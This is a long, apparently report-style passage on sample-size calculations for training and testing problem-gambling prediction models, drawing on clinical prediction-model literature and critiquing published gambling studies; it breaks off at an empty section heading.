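A test set measures how well a finished model performs, so its size should depend on how precise that measurement has to be. The model's complexity does not matter, and a deep network needs no more test data than a logistic regression. This is because, as *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* explains, testing a model does not involve learning how the predictors relate to the outcome.

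### From a margin of error to a number of people

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the performance measure on which the decision depends.
2. Guess its value and decide how large a margin of error is acceptable.
3. Work out how many positive cases give that margin.
4. Divide by the base rate to get the number of people to label.

If the operator's main worry is missing problem gamblers, the measure is sensitivity. With $n_1$ positive cases, the standard error of the measured sensitivity is $\sqrt{Se(1-Se)/n_1}$, and the 95% margin $m$ is 1.96 times that. Solving for $n_1$ and dividing by the base rate $p$ gives

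$$n_1 = \frac{1.96^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m^2}, \qquad N = \frac{n_1}{p}$$

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give the same formula and similar ones for other measures that depend on a threshold. They generally suggest a 95% interval no wider than 0.1, or five percentage points either side of the estimate.

Suppose the operator sets its threshold low enough to expect a sensitivity of 75%. To estimate that sensitivity within five percentage points, the operator needs $n_1 = 3.84 \times 0.1875 / 0.0025$, or about 289 positive cases.

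| Margin | Positive cases | People to label at a 2% base rate | People to label at a 16% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 73 | 3,650 | 460 |
| ±5 points | 289 | 14,450 | 1,800 |
| ±3 points | 801 | 40,050 | 5,000 |

Halving the margin of error requires a sample four times as large. The operator that labels 5,000 customers and keeps a fifth for testing would have about 20 positive cases and a margin of 19 points, so it could hardly tell a good detector from a poor one. Even if it used all 100 positive cases for testing, the margin would be 8.5 points.

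The number of positive cases needed depends less on the expected sensitivity than on the margin of error. It peaks at 385 for an expected sensitivity of 50% and falls to 139 for one of 90%. An operator who cannot predict the sensitivity can plan for 385.

Measuring specificity requires far fewer people than measuring sensitivity because nearly everyone is a negative case. At a base rate of 2%, fewer than 300 people are enough to estimate a specificity of 75% to within five percentage points.

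The operator should survey more people than these totals. A sample of 14,450 has only about an even chance of containing at least 289 positive cases, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 15,900 people. Some answers will also be unusable. Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, studied customers of a North American gambling website and discarded everyone who finished the nine PGSI questions in under a minute, which removed 519 of 2,130 players (24%). At the same rate, the operator would have to collect about 19,100 questionnaires to keep 14,450.

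### When a model misses nobody

If a vendor tests a detector on 30 problem gamblers and it catches all of them, the formula above gives a margin of error of zero, even though 30 cases are too few to show that the detector never misses. Whittle and colleagues warn that this kind of interval is unreliable for small samples and for proportions close to 0 or 1.

A better approach is to work out how high the true miss rate could be without making a perfect result very unlikely. If the model misses a share $r$ of all problem gamblers, the chance that it misses none of $n$ is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives

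$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector misses none of n positive cases, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 30 cases and no misses, the limit is about 10%, and a single miss would raise it to about 15%. To show that a detector misses no more than 1% of problem gamblers, a vendor would need about 300 positive cases without a miss. At a base rate of 2%, that means labelling about 15,000 customers.

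The rule applies to false alarms too. If a detector flags none of 300 unharmed customers, its true false-alarm rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a model that catches 75% of problem gamblers has a precision of only 60% if 2% of customers are problem gamblers.

### Precision does not carry over

A precision measured in one population can be badly wrong for another. With the same symbols as before,

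$$\text{precision} = \frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p)}$$

A model with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity has a precision of 36% at a base rate of 16%, but only about 6% at a base rate of 2%. The operator expects to build a weaker model, with an AUC of 0.75. Assuming the same bell curves as in the earlier table of results, a threshold that catches 75% of problem gamblers would give that model a specificity of about 61% and, at the 2% base rate, a precision of about 4%.

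In *Development and validation of a prediction model for online gambling problems*, Perrot, Hardouin and colleagues (2022) tested a model on 1,472 French customers who bet online on poker, horse races or sports. Of these, 110 scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index. The model flagged 383 customers, 83 of them correctly, a precision of 22%. At a 2% base rate, the same sensitivity (75%) and specificity (78%) would give a precision of 6.5%.

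An operator that sees high precision reported for a detector should therefore look for the detector's sensitivity and specificity and use them to recalculate precision at its own base rate. Whittle and colleagues describe those two measures as relatively unaffected by the base rate, although they can change if the new population differs in other ways, such as the severity of its positive cases.

The suggested margin of five points is also too wide to be useful for a precision of 6%, because the interval would run from about 1% to 11%. A margin of one point is more sensible and requires about 2,090 flagged customers. A model with 75% sensitivity and specificity would flag that many in a sample of about 8,000.

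### The extra demands of AUC and calibration

*Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) recommends calculating the sample size needed for each important measure and using the largest. The measures include the AUC, two measures of calibration and, if someone will act on the predictions, a measure of practical benefit.

For the AUC they use a formula for the standard error by the statistician Robert Newcombe, and they found the required sample size by trial and error on a computer because they thought a direct solution impossible. Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size when externally validating*, published seven direct solutions, five of which came from AI models. The one they recommend, from a system called MathGPT, is

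$$N = \frac{A\delta + \sqrt{A^2\delta^2 + 16A(1-\delta)}}{4}$$

where $C$ is the expected AUC, $SE$ is the target standard error, and

$$A = \frac{C(1-C)}{SE^2\,p(1-p)}, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-C}{2-C} + \frac{C}{1+C}$$

For an AUC of 0.75, a base rate of 2% and a margin of 0.05 (a standard error of 0.0255), $N$ is about 4,620, including 92 positive cases. This is fewer people than sensitivity requires, but the resulting interval of 0.70 to 0.80 is wide for a measure on which random guessing gives 0.5. Halving the margin to 0.025 takes about 18,500 people.

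Calibration needs two checks. The first is the observed/expected ratio, the actual number of positive cases divided by the number the model predicted. Its ideal value is 1. The required sample is

$$N = \frac{1-p}{p\,SE^2}$$

where $SE$ is now the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. A value of 0.1 gives an interval of about 0.82 to 1.22 and requires 4,900 people at the operator's base rate.

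A model can pass that check while overestimating some people's risk and underestimating others'. The second check, the calibration slope, detects one common pattern of such errors. The analysts fit a logistic regression that predicts the actual outcomes from the log-odds of the model's predictions. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, often because of overfitting.

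Estimating the slope usually takes more data than estimating either the AUC or the observed/expected ratio. Riley and colleagues considered a model that predicts the failure of mechanical heart valves, which happened to 1.8% of patients. They calculated that estimating the slope would require 9,835 people, 177 of them with a valve failure, which made it the measure that determined the overall sample size. Estimating the AUC alone, with an expected value of 0.8, would have required only 4,252 people.

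The next table applies the same approach to the operator. The figure for the slope assumes that the model's log-odds are normally distributed within the positive cases and within the negative cases, with the same variance in both. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, call this assumption a last resort and suggest a pilot study as an alternative.

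| Measure | Expected value | Target 95% interval | Positive cases | People to label at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 92 | 4,620 |
| Observed/expected ratio | 1 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 98 | 4,900 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.85 to 1.15 | 204 | 10,200 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 70% to 80% | 289 | 14,450 |

Whittle and colleagues expect the slope to need the largest sample in most studies, but in the operator's case sensitivity needs a larger one. Their main example is a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. Because 43% of those patients were positive cases, 413 people were enough to estimate a sensitivity of 87%. At a base rate of 2%, it would take about 8,900 people to get the same number of positive cases. Which measure needs the larger sample also depends on the chosen margins, and there is no natural way to compare a margin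 of five percentage points for sensitivity with one of 0.15 for the slope.

### Rules of thumb and practical benefit

Many researchers skip these calculations and use a fixed number of positive cases. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published medical models on samples of various sizes and recommended at least 100 positive cases, ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites an earlier suggestion of at least 100 positive and 100 negative cases, preferably more than 250 of each.

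These rules are better than ignoring the base rate, but no single number suits every model. The covid-19 model needed 408 positive cases for a precise slope, more than twice as many as the heart-valve model, even though it needed less than a tenth as many people. One reason is that precision depends on how spread out the predictions are. If a model gives everyone a similar risk, it is hard to tell whether people with higher predictions fare worse. In simulations of the covid-19 model with about 100 positive cases, the observed risk for patients with the same prediction varied by 20 to 25 percentage points between samples, even though the model was perfectly calibrated.

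A smaller sample can be enough for estimating net benefit, which measures whether acting on a model's predictions does more good than harm. It counts the positive cases caught and subtracts the false alarms, divided by the number worth accepting to catch one case. In the heart-valve example, Riley and colleagues used a risk threshold of 8%, which means accepting 11.5 false alarms per case caught. Estimating net benefit precisely at that threshold would take 6,443 people, about two-thirds of the number the slope required.

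*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) questions whether a precise estimate of net benefit is the right goal. It proposes estimating the value of information instead, which is how much collecting more data is expected to improve the decision about using the model. In a case study of covid-19 patients, this approach suggested considerably smaller samples than precise calibration did. Smaller samples can be enough because a model can be so clearly useful or useless that further measurement would not change the decision. An operator that reports its detector's sensitivity to a regulator still needs the larger sample, because other people will rely on the figure itself.

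### Comparing two detectors

Power calculations become useful again when the operator has to choose between two detectors. Suppose the old one catches 75% of problem gamblers and the new one 80%. An efficient way to detect this difference is to run both on the same test set and look at the positive cases where they disagree, because cases that both catch or both miss don't show which is better.

If they disagree on 15% of positive cases, the new detector must catch 10% that the old one misses, and the old one 5% that the new one misses. Writing $\psi$ for the share of disagreements and $\Delta$ for the difference in sensitivity, the number of positive cases for 80% power at the 5% significance level is

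$$n_1 = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.842\sqrt{\psi - \Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With $\psi = 0.15$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, the test set needs about 470 positive cases, which means sampling about 23,500 people at a base rate of 2%. The two detectors would disagree on only about 70 of those cases, and the new one would be right on roughly 47 of them and the old one on 23.

The disagreement rate makes a large difference, and the developers can only guess it before they run both models:

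| Share of positive cases on which the detectors disagree | Positive cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% (the new detector catches everyone the old one does, and more) | 155 |
| 15% | 470 |
| 25% | 783 |

Testing each detector on a separate sample would take about 1,094 positive cases per detector, or 109,400 people in all. This is a strong argument for the shared benchmark that Ghaharian and colleagues want. In *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, Ajhari, Aji and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 studies, including 15 on detecting gambling websites and nine on detecting harm. They concluded that the datasets and protocols differed too much to compare performance directly. *powerROC* (2025) describes a standalone web tool that calculates the sample size for comparisons based on the AUC.

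### What published gambling studies can support

Researchers who predict PGSI scores from account data usually report sensitivity or AUC to two or three digits. The table gives 95% intervals for some of their results. Perrot and colleagues reported the intervals for their AUCs. The others come from the formulas above or, for sensitivity, from the Wilson interval, a standard method that works better in small samples.

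| Study | People in the whole dataset | People in the test set | Positive cases in the test set | Reported result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrot and colleagues, skill games | 7,359 | 1,472 | 110 | Sensitivity 75% | 67% to 83% |
| | | | | AUC 0.82 | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| Perrot and colleagues, lotteries | 5,079 | 1,016 | 11 | Sensitivity 55% | 28% to 79% |
| | | | | AUC 0.76 | 0.59 to 0.93 |
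| Auer and Griffiths, 2022 | 945 | 189 | About 50 | AUC 0.729 | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Auer and Griffiths, 2026 | 963 | 193 | 29 | Sensitivity 52% | 34% to 69% |
| | | | | AUC 0.789 | 0.70 to 0.88 |

No study in the table measures sensitivity to within five points. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Perrot and colleagues used two test sets of similar size, but 7.4% of the players of skill games were problem gamblers, compared with only 0.8% of the lottery players. The lottery test set therefore has a tenth as many positive cases and an AUC interval four times as wide. Measuring a sensitivity of 75% to within five points would take about 3,900 players of skill games or 36,000 lottery players.

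Perrot and colleagues also calculated "corrected" results, which excluded misclassified people when there was a plausible explanation for the error, such as that they gambled mostly offline, where the model had no data on them. This removed 12 of the 27 problem gamblers the skill-games model had missed and none of the 83 it had caught, so its sensitivity rose from 75% to 85%. The analysis helps to explain the errors, but the higher figure is not a fair estimate of performance, because an operator cannot exclude such customers in advance. Auer and Griffiths nevertheless quote the 85% in their 2026 paper as the share of problem gamblers the model correctly identified.

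Auer and Griffiths began that study with 1,611 players, of whom 209 scored 8 or more. They excluded the 648 who played only lottery games, leaving 963 players with 168 positive cases for the models. An 80/20 split should have put about 34 of those cases in the test set. The published sensitivity, precision and accuracy of all five models fit a test set of 193 players with 29 positive cases, so the split seems to have been slightly unlucky. A model that flagged nobody would have been 85% accurate on those players, and none of the five exceeded 83%.

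With so few positive cases, it is also hard to tell which algorithm is best. In the earlier casino study by Auer and Griffiths, the random forest scored higher than gradient boosting, but the interval for gradient boosting's AUC of 0.67 runs from 0.58 to 0.76 and overlaps heavily with the random forest's. A proper test would compare the two models' scores player by player. In the 2026 study, logistic regression came first with 0.789 and the random forest had 0.776, a gap far smaller than the margin of error on either figure.

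Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, again found a different model to be best, this time XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. They surveyed 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites and reached an AUC of about 0.75 from account data alone. Adding two survey answers, on satisfaction with gambling and the number of betting accounts held, raised it to 0.85. Heirene's research summary gives a sensitivity of 65% to 76%, a specificity of 71% to 84% and a precision of 33% to 50%, but no count of positive cases.

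Those figures imply a base rate of roughly 16% to 20%, or between 235 and 290 positive cases in the whole sample. If the researchers used every case for testing, the margin of error on their sensitivity estimate would be five or six percentage points. If they held out a fifth of the sample, it would be 12 or 13.

Missing case counts also make it harder to judge whether a detector remains reliable over time. Murch and Kairouz (2023), in *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System*, report a sensitivity of 81.94% for a gambling website in Quebec in 2019 and 81.88% in 2022, from samples of 9,145 and 11,258 users. Even with 500 positive cases in each test set, the difference between the two figures would have a margin of error of almost five points, so the true sensitivity could have risen or fallen by several points between 2019 and 2022.

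## Sizing the training set for logistic regression

A training set, unlike a test set, has to grow with the number of things the model must learn. Logistic regression learns one coefficient for each predictor parameter, plus an intercept $b_0$ that sets the overall level of risk. With the operator's 20 parameters, the model is

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{risk}}{1-\text{risk}}\right) = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{20}x_{20}$$

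The left-hand side is the log-odds of being a problem gambler, and $x_1$ to $x_{20}$ are facts from the customer's account. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, chooses the coefficients that make the recorded labels most probable.

With few positive cases, this method makes the coefficients too extreme. Suppose betting at night has nothing to do with problem gambling. The average amount of night betting among 32 problem gamblers will still differ a little from the average among other customers by chance, and the model will give night betting a nonzero coefficient as a result. Twenty such chance differences spread the predictions out more than the true risks, so the calibration slope in new customers falls below 1. For 32 cases, the formula derived below gives a slope of about 0.59. A customer with a predicted risk of 10% would then have a true risk of about 5%.

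In the worst case, a coefficient has no finite estimate. If every problem gambler in the sample has cancelled a withdrawal, and some other customers never have, the fit keeps improving as the coefficient for cancelled withdrawals grows. Statisticians call this separation, and small samples are prone to it.

### The rule of ten

Many researchers require at least ten positive cases for each predictor parameter, which would mean 200 positive cases for the operator. They must count every parameter they consider, even those they later drop. A predictor with three categories uses two parameters, and a curved relationship uses two or more.

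The rule comes mainly from simulation studies in the 1990s. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues) points out that those studies focused more on the bias and precision of coefficients than on the accuracy of predicted risks. The evidence was also inconsistent. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) notes that only one of three earlier simulation studies supported a minimum of ten events per variable. It traces much of the disagreement to how the studies handled separation, and finds that the problems with having few events per variable also depend on other factors, such as the total sample size.

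In *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models*, further simulations by van Smeden and Moons showed that events per parameter had no strong relation to performance on new people. The number of predictors, the total sample size and the share of positive cases together predicted performance better.

Other researchers have proposed minimums from below ten to 50 positive cases per parameter, but no single number can be right for every model. *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (2019) calculates that a model for diagnosing Chagas disease needs at least 4.8 positive cases per parameter, while one for predicting recurrent blood clots needs at least 23.

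### A formula for limiting overfitting

That 2019 paper replaced the rule with criteria that depend on the model and the population. The most important one limits the expected overfitting. Its formula follows from four steps, in which $p$ is the number of parameters (not the base rate, as it was earlier) and $n$ is the number of people in the training set:

1. Measure how much better the model fits the training data than a model that gives everyone the same risk. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio statistic, $\chi^2$. Each useless parameter adds 1 to it on average, so 20 columns of random numbers would produce a $\chi^2$ of about 20.
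2. Treat $p/\chi^2$ as the share of the apparent fit that is due to chance. The remainder, $S = 1 - p/\chi^2$, is the shrinkage factor, by which the analysts would have to multiply the coefficients to correct the overfitting. It is also the calibration slope to expect in new people.
3. Convert $\chi^2$ to the Cox-Snell $R^2$, a measure of fit: $R^2_{\text{apparent}} = 1 - e^{-\chi^2/n}$.
4. Because part of the apparent fit is chance, assume that the fit in new people is $R^2 = S \times R^2_{\text{apparent}}$.

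Combining these equations and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{p}{(S-1)\,\ln\left(1 - \dfrac{R^2}{S}\right)}$$

The usual target is $S = 0.9$, which means that $\chi^2$ should be ten times what random numbers would produce.

The analysts must also supply $R^2$, the fit they expect in new people. They can work it out from the AUC and the base rate by assuming, as before, that the scores of positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.75 and a base rate of 2% give an $R^2$ of about 0.0175. This sounds hopeless, but the Cox-Snell $R^2$ cannot reach 1 for a yes-or-no outcome, and at this base rate its maximum is 0.178. For the operator,

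$$n = \frac{20}{(0.9-1)\,\ln(1 - 0.0175/0.9)} \approx 10{,}200$$

The training set needs about 10,200 people, including 204 positive cases, or 10.2 per parameter. (Rounding $R^2$ to 0.018 would give 9,900 people and 198 cases.) The rule of ten happens to be right for the operator, but only because of the expected AUC:

| Expected AUC | $R^2$ | People to label at a 2% base rate | Positive cases | Positive cases per parameter |
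|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.0058 | 31,000 | 620 | 31 |
| 0.70 | 0.0107 | 16,800 | 336 | 17 |
| 0.75 | 0.0175 | 10,200 | 204 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 0.0268 | 6,600 | 132 | 7 |

A weaker model needs more data because chance makes up a larger share of its apparent fit. Analysts who overestimate the AUC will therefore make the training set too small. When they have no idea what $R^2$ to expect, they commonly assume 15% of its maximum. Riley and colleagues describe this as conservative, but for the operator it would mean an $R^2$ of 0.027, equivalent to an AUC of 0.80, and a training set a third too small.

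The base rate has little effect on the number of positive cases required. At 0.9%, the lowest of the earlier estimates for people who gamble, the operator would need about 201 cases, and at 4.0% it would need about 210. But the operator would have to label 22,300 people at the lower rate and 5,300 at the higher rate.

### Criteria that are too lax for rare harms

Riley and colleagues recommend checking three other criteria and using the largest sample size that any of the four produces. For the operator, the usual targets give these results:

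| Criterion | Usual target | People | Positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Shrinkage factor of 0.9 | 10,200 | 204 |
| Optimism in the measured fit | At most 0.05 | 2,220 | 44 |
| Average error of the predicted risks | At most 5 percentage points | 240 | 5 |
| Margin of error for the average risk | At most 5 percentage points | 31 | Fewer than 1 |

The last row uses the formula for the number of positive cases needed to measure sensitivity, with the base rate in place of the sensitivity. A margin of five points is reasonable for an outcome that affects half the population but useless for one that affects 2%, because the interval would run from below zero to 7%. A random sample of 31 customers would more often than not contain no problem gamblers. Tightening the margin to half a point, for an interval of 1.5% to 2.5%, raises the requirement to about 3,010 people, including about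 60 positive cases.

The other fixed targets have the same weakness. The allowed average error of five percentage points is more than twice the average risk. The optimism criterion applies to Nagelkerke's $R^2$, which is the Cox-Snell $R^2$ divided by its maximum. The operator expects a value of about 0.10, so optimism of 0.05 would make the model's fit appear 50% better than it is. Limiting the optimism to a tenth of the expected fit would take about 11,300 people, slightly more than the overfitting criterion requires.

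### Why the right average is not enough

The overfitting formula targets the average slope over many hypothetical training sets, but the operator will have only one. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (Pavlou, Omar and Ambler, 2025) identifies two problems with relying on the formula.

The calculation gives too small a sample when the model separates people well, because the approximation in step 2 assumes that predicted risks do not vary much. To reach an average slope of 0.9, analysts may have to increase the sample size by 20% for an AUC of 0.80, by 50% for 0.85 and by 100% for 0.90. Pavlou and colleagues suggest entering a lower AUC to compensate. With a base rate of 10%, they would replace 0.85 with 0.804. At the operator's AUC and base rate, the correction adds only 2% or 3% to the sample size.

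The variation between training sets matters more to the operator. Pavlou and colleagues calculate the chance of getting an acceptable slope, which they define as one between 0.85 and 1.15. In simulations with an AUC of 0.70 and a base rate of 10%, they chose each sample size so that the median slope was 0.9. The slope was acceptable in 73% of models with 12 predictors but only 54% of models with four. Models with few predictors are riskier here because the formula gives smaller sample sizes for them. Raising the chance to 80% required 2.7 times as many people for four predictors, and hardly any more for 18 or above.

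Researchers checked the method on records of 16,679 patients who had heart valve surgery, 7% of whom died in hospital. For a model with 11 predictors, the standard calculation gave a sample size of 2,250, while an 80% chance of an acceptable slope required 2,740. They drew 200 training sets of each size from the records and tested each model on the remaining patients. Both sample sizes performed as intended.

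Their approximate formulas can be applied to the operator. The last two columns of the table use the same rough assumptions as the earlier estimates for 32 positive cases.

| People labelled | Positive cases | Average slope | Chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 | AUC in new customers | 95% interval for a customer whose risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 32 | 0.59 | 1% | 0.70 | 0.4% to 9% |
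| 5,000 | 100 | 0.82 | 35% | 0.73 | 0.8% to 4.9% |
| 10,200 | 204 | 0.90 | 77% | 0.74 | 1.1% to 3.7% |
| 14,200 | 284 | 0.93 | 90% | 0.74 | 1.2% to 3.4% |
| 26,000 | 520 | 0.96 | 99% | 0.75 | 1.3% to 3.0% |

With 10,200 people, the operator has almost a one-in-four chance of an unacceptable slope. It would need about 14,200 people to reduce that chance to one in ten, and about 26,000 to have a 90% chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. Ranking customers takes much less data than estimating their risks, since the AUC hardly improves after the first 5,000. An operator that will only contact the highest-scoring customers can therefore accept a smaller sample than one that will tell customers their risk.

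An operator that cannot afford 10,200 labels can consider fewer predictors, as long as it chooses them without looking at how they relate to the labels. Cutting the number from 20 to 10 halves the sample size given by the overfitting formula, to 5,100. However, the chance of an acceptable slope would fall to 69%, and raising it to 80% would take about 6,800 labels. The saving is smaller still if the discarded predictors were useful, because dropping them would lower the expected AUC.

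Analysts can also adapt an existing model, perhaps one from a similar operator. Riley and colleagues note that they can keep its coefficients and re-estimate only the intercept, or the intercept and a single number that multiplies all the coefficients. Re-estimating the intercept requires only a precise estimate of the average risk, for which about 3,010 people would be enough.

### Simulating the study before running it

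The formulas apply to ordinary logistic regression and a few measures of performance. The 2026 framework from Riley and colleagues uses simulation instead, so analysts can apply it to any way of building a model:

1. Specify the predictors, their distribution in the population, and a reference model that stands in for the truth.
2. Generate a large artificial population, typically at least 100,000 people, and use the reference model to give each person a true risk and an outcome.
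3. Generate a training set of the planned size in the same way and fit a model to it exactly as planned, including any selection of predictors.
4. Apply the fitted model to the artificial population and measure its performance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times.
6. Change the sample size until the results are good enough.

The results yield two quantities. *Model degradation* is the fitted model's performance minus the reference model's, both measured in the target population. It differs from optimism, which compares a model's performance on its own training data with its performance on new people. *Assurance* is the chance that a training set of the planned size will produce a model that meets a stated target, such as a slope between 0.85 and 1.15.

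Riley and colleagues tried the framework on a model for women with pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy that raises blood pressure. The model has ten parameters and predicts complications before the women leave hospital. The reference model had an AUC of 0.76. Ordinary logistic regression reached an average AUC of 0.68 when trained on 75 women and 0.75 when trained on 456, the minimum according to the overfitting formula. With 456 women, the average slope was 0.89, almost exactly as the formula predicts, but only 57% of the models had a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. The 95% intervals for individual women's predictions were still 25 percentage points wide on average.

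Complications affected 68% of the women, so the scarcer group was the women without complications, about 146 of the 456. The high base rate also makes one of the results look better than it would for a rare harm. Even with 75 women, the models achieved about 88% of the reference model's net benefit, but flagging every woman also achieves 88%. A model that learned nothing would flag every woman, because it would give each of them a risk of about 68%, which is above the 50% threshold. At a 2% base rate and a threshold of, say, 5%, such a model would flag nobody and have no net benefit.

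The framework depends on the reference model, which analysts have to guess. They can allow for their uncertainty by drawing the reference model at random from several plausible ones. In the pre-eclampsia example, letting the true AUC vary from 0.71 to 0.82 made little difference to the results.

### Penalised regression

Since overfitting makes coefficients too large, one remedy is to shrink them. Penalised regression does this during fitting by subtracting a penalty for large coefficients from the measure of fit. Ridge regression pulls all the coefficients towards zero, while the lasso sets some of them to exactly zero, which drops those predictors. Analysts usually choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to part of the training data and testing it on the rest.

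The pre-eclampsia simulations show how far this helps:

| Method | Women in the training set | Average slope (95% range) | Chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 75 | 0.45 (0.17 to 0.83) | 2% | 0.68 |
| Ridge | 75 | 1.80 (0.34 to 7.15) | 21% | 0.70 |
| Lasso | 75 | 0.95 (0 to 3.18) | 18% | 0.65 |
| No penalty | 456 | 0.89 (0.69 to 1.14) | 57% | 0.75 |
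| Ridge | 456 | 1.10 (0.82 to 1.50) | 62% | 0.74 |
| Lasso | 456 | 0.99 (0.76 to 1.33) | 75% | 0.74 |

With 75 women, the lasso's average slope was close to ideal at 0.95, but some of the models behind that average shrank far too much and others far too little. A Bayesian version of ridge regression, which allows for uncertainty about the penalty, had a 70% chance of an acceptable slope with 456 women. It needed about 1,000 women, more than twice the formula's minimum, to reach 90%.

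Penalties are unreliable in small samples because analysts have to estimate their strength from the same scarce data. Riley and colleagues' 2020 guide explains that if a model fits the training data very well by chance, the data also suggest that it needs little shrinkage, so the correction tends to be weakest when overfitting is worst. The lasso's choice of predictors is also unstable and might differ in another sample of the same size.

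Pavlou and colleagues found a similar limit with a simpler method, which fits an ordinary logistic regression and then multiplies all the coefficients by one estimated shrinkage factor. With six predictors, the method raised the chance of an acceptable slope only from 60% to 65%. With ten, it reduced the sample needed for an 80% chance from 2,460 people to about 2,000. They recommend planning the sample size without counting on shrinkage, then applying it unless the model has very few predictors. This advice makes sense for the operator, whose 20 parameters are enough for shrinkage to help.

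### Allowing for missing data

All these calculations assume that every person in the training set has a value for every predictor. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (Martin, Bladon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 240 scenarios in which some values were missing. The models had ten predictors and a base rate of 20%, for which the overfitting formula gave a minimum of 897 people.

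In their main scenarios, a training set of that size with complete data had a 53% chance of producing a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. The chance fell below 40% when 40% to 60% of the people lacked at least one value. Discarding those people gave the worst overfitting. Filling in the missing values with estimates based on the other predictors worked better, but when 60% of people had missing values, matching the results from complete data still took twice the minimum sample. The lasso corrected the average slope but did not make individual models more reliable.

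To allow roughly for missing values, Martin and colleagues suggest dividing the sample size by $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the share of people with a missing value. If 10% of the operator's customers joined too recently to have a full account history, it would need about 11,300 customers instead of 10,200. Missing labels need a separate allowance. If the operator also had to discard 24% of its questionnaires, as Auer and Griffiths did in their 2026 study, it would need about 14,900.

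Martin and colleagues prefer simulation to this rule where possible. One of their examples suggests that missing data may not be the main difficulty. They planned a model with 21 parameters to predict deaths in intensive care, using records in which 22% of the data were missing. The formula gave a sample size of 2,836 patients, but at that size the chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 was below 45% for every method, even with complete data. Doubling the sample to 5,672 patients raised that chance above 70% for every method except discarding incomplete records. They repeated each simulation only 100 times, so these percentages have a margin of error of about ten points.

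### What researchers do in practice

*Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, the review of 119 medical studies mentioned at the start of the report, compared actual sample sizes with the minimums from the 2019 criteria. The median of these minimums was 971 people and 211 positive cases, or nine positive cases per parameter. Using the rule of ten would have given the wrong result for 12 of the studies. Five satisfied the rule but fell below the calculated minimum, and seven met the minimum but not the rule.

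A study's AUC was a poor guide to whether its sample was large enough. The median AUC was 0.84 in studies that met the minimum sample size and 0.83 in those that did not. The review used these AUCs to calculate the minimums, but 21 of the 94 were measured on the training data. AUCs measured this way are usually too high, which makes the calculated minimums too low, so the true shortfalls were probably larger.

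Some studies increased their shortfall by holding back part of their data for testing. Without that and similar losses, the median shortfall would have been 63 positive cases instead of 75. Riley and colleagues recommend bootstrapping instead of splitting the data. Analysts draw new samples from the training data at random, with repeats allowed, and refit the model to each. They measure how much worse each refitted model does on the original data than on its own sample, and subtract the average difference from the final model's performance on the training data. The operator could then use all its positive cases for both training and testing, but 204 cases would still leave a margin of error of about six percentage points on a sensitivity of 75%.

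*Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer*, a 2010 review, found that 77% of studies gave no reason for their sample size. Researchers who give a reason can still make mistakes. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* (2026) acknowledges that it mistakenly planned for ten patients per variable instead of ten positive cases per variable. Only 18 of its 115 patients had the outcome, which left three positive cases for each variable in the model.

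*Nutritional risk and cancer pain as determinants of radiotherapy-induced severe lymphocytopenia* (2026) reports 13.7 positive cases per variable, but counts only the three predictors in its final model. It states that at least 119 patients were needed, but the study had only 97. With its stated inputs ($R^2$ of 0.10, three parameters and a base rate of 42.3%), however, the overfitting formula gives 255 patients, and estimating the average risk to within five percentage points requires about 375.

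## How data needs grow from logistic regression to deep networks

A logistic regression estimates only how strongly each predictor relates to the risk, because the analyst has already fixed the shape of the relationship. If the model includes monthly losses, one coefficient describes their effect, and every extra €100 changes the log-odds by the same amount. More flexible models drop that assumption. They can fit an effect of losses that appears only above a certain level, or only among customers who also bet at night, but they have to estimate these patterns from the same few positive cases.

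Twenty predictors form 190 pairs, so a logistic regression with a coefficient for every pair would have 210 parameters instead of 20. If the extra terms did not improve the fit, the operator would need a training set of about 107,000 people, including 2,140 positive cases, instead of 10,200 people under the overfitting formula. Flexible models search a similarly large set of patterns without estimating every coefficient separately, and some of those patterns will look convincing by chance.

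### Forests, boosted trees and networks

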